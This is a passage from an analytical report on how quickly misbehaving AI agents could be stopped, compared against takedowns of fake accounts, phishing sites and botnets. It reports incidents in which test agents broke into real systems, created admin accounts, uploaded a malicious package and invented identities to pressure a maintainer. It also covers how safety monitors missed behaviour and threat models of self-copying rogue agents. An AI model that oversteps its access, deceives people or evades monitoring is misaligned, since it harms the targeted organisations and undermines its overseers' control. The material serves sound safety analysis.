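- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face.

OpenAI noticed the break-in eight days after it happened. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that by then the threat had been contained for some time and the FBI had been alerted. But OpenAI had received a relevant alert 14 days before the break-in. It investigated the alert correctly up to the last step, then decided to let the test continue, which caused the delay. The people who handled the problem on 5 July also didn't know how significant the agents' message board was, although colleagues had seen it in May.

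OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and that day the company blocked the test from running.

Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. They then found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find the last copy, even though it owned the models and ran the agents on systems it controlled. An outside company trying to stop an agent that runs in several places is unlikely to be faster.

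### Four Claude incidents in old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found signs of a problem that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so at least one incident had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

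The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the machines online. Anthropic notified the partner and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed the intrusions. It eventually notified the third.

A fourth incident took far longer to find, between six and eight months. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but had missed a group of runs that also had access.

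Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is stronger evidence than a list of bans, because the search could also find cases that nobody had reported. The result still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself.

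Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had time to step in. One agent ended its own attack after concluding that the target was real. When researchers replayed that run from earlier points, the agent kept attacking in most replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

The fastest outside response came from PyPI, a public library of software packages. Its automated security removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. By then, 15 real systems had installed the package.

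### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament.

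| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it internally | 19 June – 12 August | At most 54 |
| Internal record until the email to Services Australia | 12 August – 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email until staff saw it | 10–11 September | 1.5 |
| First reading until staff confirmed the weakness | 11–15 September | 4 |
| Confirmation until Services Australia contacted OpenAI | 15–22 September | 7 |

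The email came 83 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which supplies the last date, gives 84 because it counts from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

The first stage is understandably slow, because OpenAI found the breach by going back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident, and nothing had drawn attention to it earlier. The second is harder to excuse, because the company already knew which agency to tell. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early results. Anthropic took three days over the same step, and its first reports also came from a quick search whose results it later had to correct.

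OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. The message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The government had made the breach public by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised the following week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

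The recipient's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency. If the agent had still been inside the portal, it would have had another day and a half there while the email went unread. A company that can pause an agent within an hour may still have no quick way to reach the people whose computers the agent has entered.

### The UK institute's test

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, from 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents with their usual safeguards off on two hacking challenges. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The institute says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm.

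The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

The institute published its report on 4 August, ten days after the activity began, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was much faster than in the Medicare case. The institute had the advantage of knowing what had just happened at OpenAI. Its job is also to find this kind of behaviour, and it has no product to sell, so a public report does it less harm than it does a model provider.

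### Emergency stops

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it now gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everyone meets these targets, the agent stops within about an hour of that detection.

Stopping the agents within an hour would have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face, but not all of it. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first extracted secret data from the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had shared working passwords and keys with other agents. They did not download Hugging Face's private source code until almost two days after that. A one-hour target would also have been too slow for some of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package.

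Response time is counted only from when monitoring detects something. In August, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with knowledge of that incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

The default after an alert may matter more than the target. In June, responders traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test run. The new rule would require them to show that a severe alert was false, which they couldn't do if the break-in were real. But the rule applies only to alerts that the system rates as severe enough.

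False alarms make it harder for a company to stop its agents quickly. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitoring wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours, which is more than six people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The company could instead pause every flagged task automatically, but that would interrupt 100 legitimate tasks a day. OpenAI says its long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. For now, it is building a system that ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond.

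OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, and whenever its stronger Astra models use tools. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its defences, which shows that it will accept a costly pause when it considers the danger serious.

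Anthropic's live monitors block a dangerous action before it happens, so no response time is needed when they work. In the company's tests, they reliably caught the behaviour from the Claude incidents. A second kind of monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the event, missed the malicious package because it relied on Claude's mistaken insistence that everything was a simulation. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed, according to Axios.

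OpenAI's August post on pacing gives targets but no measured response times. A company could get better evidence by running a dozen unannounced drills, in which it starts a harmless agent that imitates a break-in and records how long the staff on duty take to stop every copy. Fire brigades and hospitals test themselves similarly.

In an emergency, a provider could also withdraw a whole model. oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* quotes a news report that the White House once gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI. The blog is a weak source, and a deadline doesn't show how long the work took. A provider should be able to withdraw a model it hosts fairly quickly, but every honest customer would lose access too.

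### Cases that never enter the record

The companies choose which bans to announce, and their reports, like Meta's, leave out every operation the companies missed. Agent incidents have the same problem. An incident from autumn 2026 that takes eight months to find will not appear until 2027, so the recent cases in the table over-represent incidents found quickly.

The five incidents that ended unnoticed might still be unknown if OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face. That break-in prompted the searches that uncovered the Medicare breach and the first three Claude incidents, and the fourth turned up during the follow-up. An outside event made the companies look at records they already held, just as X suspended most of its Chinese accounts only after a newspaper wrote about them.

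The models in the agent cases ran without the safeguards that customers get, so these cases may make ordinary commercial agents look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI found that its ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in one hacking test. But a company can read every step of its own tests, and it may see less of what customers' agents do because some customers' contracts forbid it to keep their prompts.

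All the banned customers used services that OpenAI or Anthropic ran, so the companies could see their requests and close their accounts. These response times don't apply to the influence campaigns that reportedly ran hundreds of agents on freely available Chinese models.

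## Does the takedown record predict how fast agents could be removed?

Written out in full, the argument from fake accounts to AI agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks that break platform rules often survive for weeks or months, and some of the operations behind them survive for years.
2. Identifiable causes explain this. Platforms are afraid of suspending real users, operators replace lost accounts cheaply, many accounts give nothing away before they act, investigators have more urgent cases, and no single company sees a whole operation.
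3. The same causes act on AI agents.
4. Agents would therefore be slow to remove as well.

The evidence supports the claim about survival, as long as "often" doesn't mean "usually". Twitter suspended most of the spam accounts in the 2011 study within a day. The causes of delay are also real, but nobody has measured how many days each one adds, which is a serious gap when predicting how fast agents could be removed. If most of the delay comes from low priority, companies might stop a dangerous agent within hours, because it would not be a low priority. The danger would make little difference if most of the delay comes from concealment, at least until somebody noticed the agent.

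The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that nothing else about agents changes the speed of removal very much. Even if a platform were as slow to remove an agent's accounts as a bot's, the delay wouldn't matter if the company behind the model switched the agent off the same day. Agents could also be slow to remove for a reason that few fake accounts share, such as being able to copy themselves to new machines.

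### The same causes, applied to agents

Whether the same causes apply to AI agents depends on who runs the agent and which model it uses. The table compares the four cases with scripted bots. It omits one cause, low priority, because that depends on the harm an agent does and hardly at all on who runs it.

| Cause of delay | (a) Known customer, company-run model | (b) Stolen or resold access | (c) Hostile operator, open-weight model | (d) Nobody in control |
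|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of cutting off honest users | Weaker: the provider can ask the customer | Strong: the key belongs to a victim or serves many customers | At least as strong | Weak once somebody has identified the agent |
| Cheap replacement | Weak: an honest customer has no wish to return | Weaker: the operator must also replace the model access | As strong | Depends on what the agent can obtain by itself |
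| Little to see in advance | Weaker: prompts often show the plan | Weaker, for the same reason | As strong | Strong if nobody reads the logs |
| No company sees everything | Weaker | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless one company runs it all |
| Rough time to stop | About ten days from detection, in one case | No good evidence | Weeks to months for its accounts, unknown for the agent | One to ten days from the alert, in one case |

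The ten days in case (a) is how long Anthropic took to investigate and ban the espionage group. Those customers were hostile, so dealing with a shop owner whose agent had started spamming people should be much quicker. But the ten days don't include the time before detection, and OpenAI's customers behind the fake Burke Institute may have had access for most of a year before they were banned.

The argument from fake accounts applies almost unchanged in case (c). Half-lives for purchased accounts in 2025 ranged from about a week to well over a year, and the AI-run networks with usable dates lasted a few months. Platforms may be even more wary of removing legitimate accounts by mistake, because many honest people now use agents too.

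The figures for case (d) come from OpenAI, which blocked its runaway test about a day after the decisive alert and found the last copy of the models nine days later. OpenAI owned the computers, but removing an abandoned agent from a rented server would involve at least one more company, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

Facebook left some networks online while it mapped them. This kind of delay should matter less for an agent that runs on a company's model, because a provider that keeps its customers' requests can ban the customer first and study the requests afterwards.

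### Who wants the agent gone

Social platforms chose much of the delay, as when X left the Chinese accounts alone for more than two months. The record may therefore be a poor guide to how fast an agent could be removed when somebody badly wants it stopped. The best evidence on how much motive matters comes from phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords.

In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) measured how long phishing sites and other illicit websites stayed online in 2007 and early 2008. They collected addresses from several sources and repeatedly checked whether each site was still up.

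| Type of site | Who tried to remove it | Sites | Average lifetime in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing in free web space, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4 |
| Phishing in free web space, unknown to the company | Nobody on its behalf | 155 | 115 |
| Phishing on "fast-flux" networks | Banks and their contractors | 314 | 96 |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 222 |
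| Recruitment of people to launder money | Mostly volunteers, as a lower priority | 67 | 308 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 2,585 | 719 |
| An online pharmacy on a fast-flux network | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 |

The sites in free web space all imitated two brands owned by one company. The company never learned of 39% of these sites, which accounted for about 95% of the group's total hours online. No law said what a removal request had to contain or punished a host for ignoring one, but most hosts complied once asked.

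This comparison could understate the value of asking for removal, since a site that stays up longer has more chances to appear on the company's list. But the sites the company missed may have differed in other ways, such as having less responsive hosts.

Fast-flux networks allow a fairer comparison of how motive and technique affect takedown times. In these networks, criminals point a web address at a constantly changing set of hijacked computers, so switching off one computer doesn't take the site offline. Phishers and an illegal pharmacy both used such networks, but the pharmacy's addresses lasted 14 times as long as the phishers'. Technique mattered less, since ordinary phishing sites in free web space lasted about half as long as the fast-flux phishing sites, averaging 48 hours when sites nobody had reported are included.

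In October 2007, criminals recruiting money launderers imitated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, on seven web addresses. All seven sites disappeared at the same moment, when none was more than 62 hours old, apparently because the firm had complained. Eight days later the same web design reappeared under the name of an invented firm, Cronos Investment. There was no real Cronos to complain, and those sites lasted nine days on average.

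AI agents will sometimes have a victim as motivated as a bank to remove them. An agent that empties accounts or breaks into a company's servers gives the victim a strong reason to find whoever can switch it off. Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping assistant in the month it launched, over a much smaller harm. Model providers also have a reputation to protect. An agent that runs a fake citizen's account has no victim this motivated, because it deceives many people, each only slightly. Similarly, the money-laundering sites harmed all the banks, but no bank pursued them, since doing so might have helped its competitors.

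A dangerous agent would probably get more attention than spam, but attention may not be enough to get it removed quickly. Almost everyone condemns child sexual abuse images, yet sites hosting them lasted a month on average. Moore and Clayton blame the way countries divide the work. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, contacted British hosts directly and expected removal within 48 hours. For sites abroad, it told only the foreign police or a partner hotline, because contacting the hosts would be "treading on other people's toes". Banks wrote to whoever ran the machine, regardless of country.

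Efforts to remove an agent that crosses borders could run into the same problem if governments insist on going through official channels. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an Australian agency to the prime minister's office.

Defenders also need to know where to direct their attention. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. Hugging Face faced the same difficulty on a small scale in a real break-in. The company knew it had an intruder four days before OpenAI told it whose agents they were.

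Even people with strong motives to remove something lose time if they don't share information. The firms that banks hired to remove phishing sites didn't share their lists of sites with one another. When a firm learned of a site some time after others had detected it, the delay kept the site up two days longer on average, according to a blog post by Clayton quoted in CircleID (2008). Two days is short compared with how long fake accounts last on social platforms, but half of a phishing site's victims might arrive in that time, and an agent could finish its task.

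Phishing removal got faster with practice. In 2003, when the crime was new, Moore and Clayton heard that hosts responded better to complaints about a stolen logo or an unlicensed font than to complaints about fraud. Individual hosts were slow the first time phishers used them and got faster once they had a routine. Most hosting companies have probably never received a request to stop a runaway AI agent, so the first few cases may go badly because of inexperience that won't last.

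### What a takedown leaves behind

A model provider can stop thousands of agents at once, which no bank could do, and most commercial agents depend on three providers. This is the best reason to think that agents could be removed faster than the record of fake accounts suggests, at least in cases (a) and (b).

The closest precedent is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Cutting the control channel stops every machine from receiving commands. Conficker, a worm that began spreading across Windows computers in November 2008, shows how well this can work and what remains afterwards.

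Each computer infected with Conficker tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day, generated by a formula, and the criminals behind it needed to own only one of them to send instructions. Researchers worked out the formula, and from late January 2009 a group that included Microsoft, antivirus firms and the organisations that run internet addresses registered or blocked the addresses before the criminals could use them. The group made two mistakes in March, which the criminals used to install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group kept up with that version too, and its effort lasted nearly a year, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010).

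Computers infected with Conficker were cleaned slowly, even though the criminals had lost control of the botnet and abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of connection records and found that nearly a million computers were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, a half-life of about a year and a half. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

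Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers with infected machines. Conficker infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth cleaning up. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because an infected machine is open to other attacks. They found that between 6% and 15% of the internet addresses infected with a newer and more dangerous botnet also had Conficker, depending on how they matched the two lists.

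An agent that loses access to its model can do less than a Conficker machine, because the remaining software can't choose what to do. But it may still hold working passwords, and its operator can connect it to another provider's model, much as the Conficker machines remained available to anyone who could reach them. If the agent runs an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, nobody can stop it by cutting off access to a provider. Each copy has everything it needs to choose its next step, so people would have to find and clean the copies one at a time, which is the part of the Conficker effort that failed.

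Open-weight agents would not necessarily linger for years as Conficker did. Conficker was small and quiet, and most owners never noticed it. A capable model ties up expensive chips, and whoever pays for them will usually want to know why they are busy. Conficker's rate of decline is therefore a more plausible guide to small models on neglected machines than to large ones in data centres.

Police tried the opposite approach with Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented out to ransomware gangs. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers, and in April they used them to uninstall the malware from all the infected computers. Emotet returned in mid-November. Another botnet, TrickBot, had installed a new version on machines it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not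 Broken* cites researchers who credit the return largely to the Conti ransomware gang, one of Emotet's customers.

Emotet was silent for ten months after the police takedown, but some of that time may have been ordinary idleness. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, points out that Emotet had already taken a break of more than five months in 2020 without a takedown. The mass uninstall did force the gang to start again from a small base, and The Record thought the gang would struggle to regain its old size in the following months.

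Emotet illustrates a risk in removing agents in cases (b) and (c), where an operator who loses everything can rebuild with help from business partners. It is weak evidence about case (d), where there is no operator to come back and the agent itself would have to rebuild.

### Adaptation and speed

Unlike scripted bots, an AI agent might look for new hosting or change its methods after a suspension, so the record of individual bot accounts could overstate how fast agents can be removed.

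The people behind bots do adapt, though, so the history of whole operations already includes a good deal of adaptation. Doppelganger's operators changed the thickness of a line to get an ad past Meta's filter, and Conficker's makers increased their number of web addresses 200-fold within months. An agent would mainly add speed and remove the need for staff. In case (c), a removal that used to set an operation back a week will probably set it back an hour. The effect would be greatest on platforms that remove accounts in daily or weekly batches.

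Case (d) depends on whether an agent can find somewhere else to run without human help. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and that agents could not stay on track through long tasks. That second finding was soon outdated, since by July OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and spent days inside another company's systems.

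Identity checks may be harder for agents to overcome than a lack of skill. A June survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and could pay for servers after their owners were gone, but it also reports that models struggled with identity verification. A hostile operator can pass the check on the agent's behalf, and so could an accomplice the agent paid. A hosting company that verifies customers properly therefore slows down case (d) far more than case (c).

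Speed also affects how much harm a removal prevents, since an agent can do serious damage within the first half-hour, as at Hugging Face. Moore and Clayton's much earlier paper, *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, compared phishing sites' removal times with their visitor numbers and concluded that removal helps but isn't fast enough to prevent all the harm.

Late removals can still be useful. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a security research blog, reported a study of spam records which found that 75% of phishing sites still alive after a week were still being advertised in new emails, as were around 60% of those alive after a month. This contradicted Moore and Clayton's 2008 suggestion that phishing sites several months old did little damage because nobody would still be sending emails to advertise them. Removing an AI agent late could also prevent harm, because an agent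 that has already stolen one company's data can go on to steal another's.

To stop the fastest harms, a company has to block the action itself, as Anthropic's live monitors try to do. The takedown record contains almost no evidence about that kind of defence. Social platforms block many accounts at registration, but that is easier than recognising that one command among thousands is an attack in the middle of a long task.

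### Agents that copy themselves

In November 2024 METR, which evaluates AI models, published a threat model it called *rogue replication*. In this scenario, an agent outside human control obtains computing power, copies its own model files to new servers and adapts when people try to shut it down. Much of the later writing on rogue AI cites it.

It describes a possible threat, and the abilities it gives the agent are assumptions. If they hold, removal becomes a different problem. A steady supply of bots and a steady removal rate produce a stable number of live accounts, but agents that copy themselves either multiply or die out. Their number falls only if:

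half-life of a copy < ln 2 × average time a copy takes to make another

If each running copy sets up a new one every ten days, the half-life of copies under removal must be below 6.9 days for the population to shrink. With a half-life of 14 days, as for purchased accounts on X in 2025, the population would double about every two weeks. With 3.5 days, it would halve every week, and 100 copies would be nearly gone in a month and a half. Removing copies four times as fast would therefore turn growth into decline, and removal speeds differ by more than that from one social platform to another.

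The copying rate in this example is invented, and it would not stay constant. Each new copy needs a machine that can run the model, and if the machine is rented, someone or something has to pay for it every month. The agents would also take over the least protected machines first and find the rest harder. The example still shows why a delay that is annoying with spam could be dangerous with agents that copy themselves, and why early removals matter more than late ones.

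*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what could be done after early removal has failed. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It examines three possible measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

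- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. One explosion strongly affects about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would protect many computers, the power grid might fail, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for an attack.
- **Shutting down the internet** would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but it would not delete them. Twelve organisations run the central servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve went dark, most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 600 undersea cables, built or planned, and over 1,000 exchange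 points.
- **Sending other AI programs after it** would do less damage. They could use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, or hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative, because a program free enough to win might itself escape control.

The paper makes a good case that these measures would probably fail or do terrible harm, but it doesn't show that an AI could reach the point where anyone would consider them. Some of the expected failures also depend on assuming that the AI is skilled. For example, Vermeer supposes that a capable AI could set up its own routes around a broken internet.

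Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, and says that they would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the targets. The paper therefore does not show that nothing could stop a rogue AI. Every removal in the takedown record was a local measure, because somebody found a particular account, website or server and asked its owner to switch it off.

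Later papers are mostly more pessimistic. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts that even RAND's extreme measures would be enough, since some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove every copy of a model is gone. The largest open models are only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and ordinary training already spreads copies across many machines.

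That is a strong argument about treaties, where one government has to convince another that it has kept nothing back. It applies less to stopping an agent, because a file on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it. Barnett gives evidence on both sides about where models can run. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes large populations of agents easier to find. But a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful, and the number of chips outside the big centres is growing. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting AI development, and the paper aims to persuade governments to act early, so it naturally focuses on what could go wrong.

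*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent leaves its original infrastructure and starts to replicate, "there is no single off switch". This is true almost by definition of copies scattered across many people's machines. Phishing sites and Conficker infections had no single off switch either, yet banks removed the phishing sites they knew about within hours, while Conficker infections lasted for years. How long scattered agents would survive depends on who is looking for them and whether the machines' owners care. The paper also names two obstacles that neither phishers nor Conficker faced. A runaway frontier model would first have to steal or rebuild its own files, then find enough hardware to run them. Both obstacles are lower for smaller open-weight models.

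METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This makes the first step of the 2024 scenario more credible. But starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it running while people try to shut it down, and inside an AI company the agents would be running on machines that one owner can switch off.

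Outside a single company, someone would have to organise the response. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no party could enforce a shutdown across many organisations once replicating agents were loose. No such authority existed for Conficker either, but companies that normally compete set one up in about two months. It helped that every infected machine used the same formula to look for orders, which might not be true of agents. Vermeer advises organising in advance, because governments and companies that had already agreed on their roles could shut down servers locally in many countries at once, which no government could do alone.
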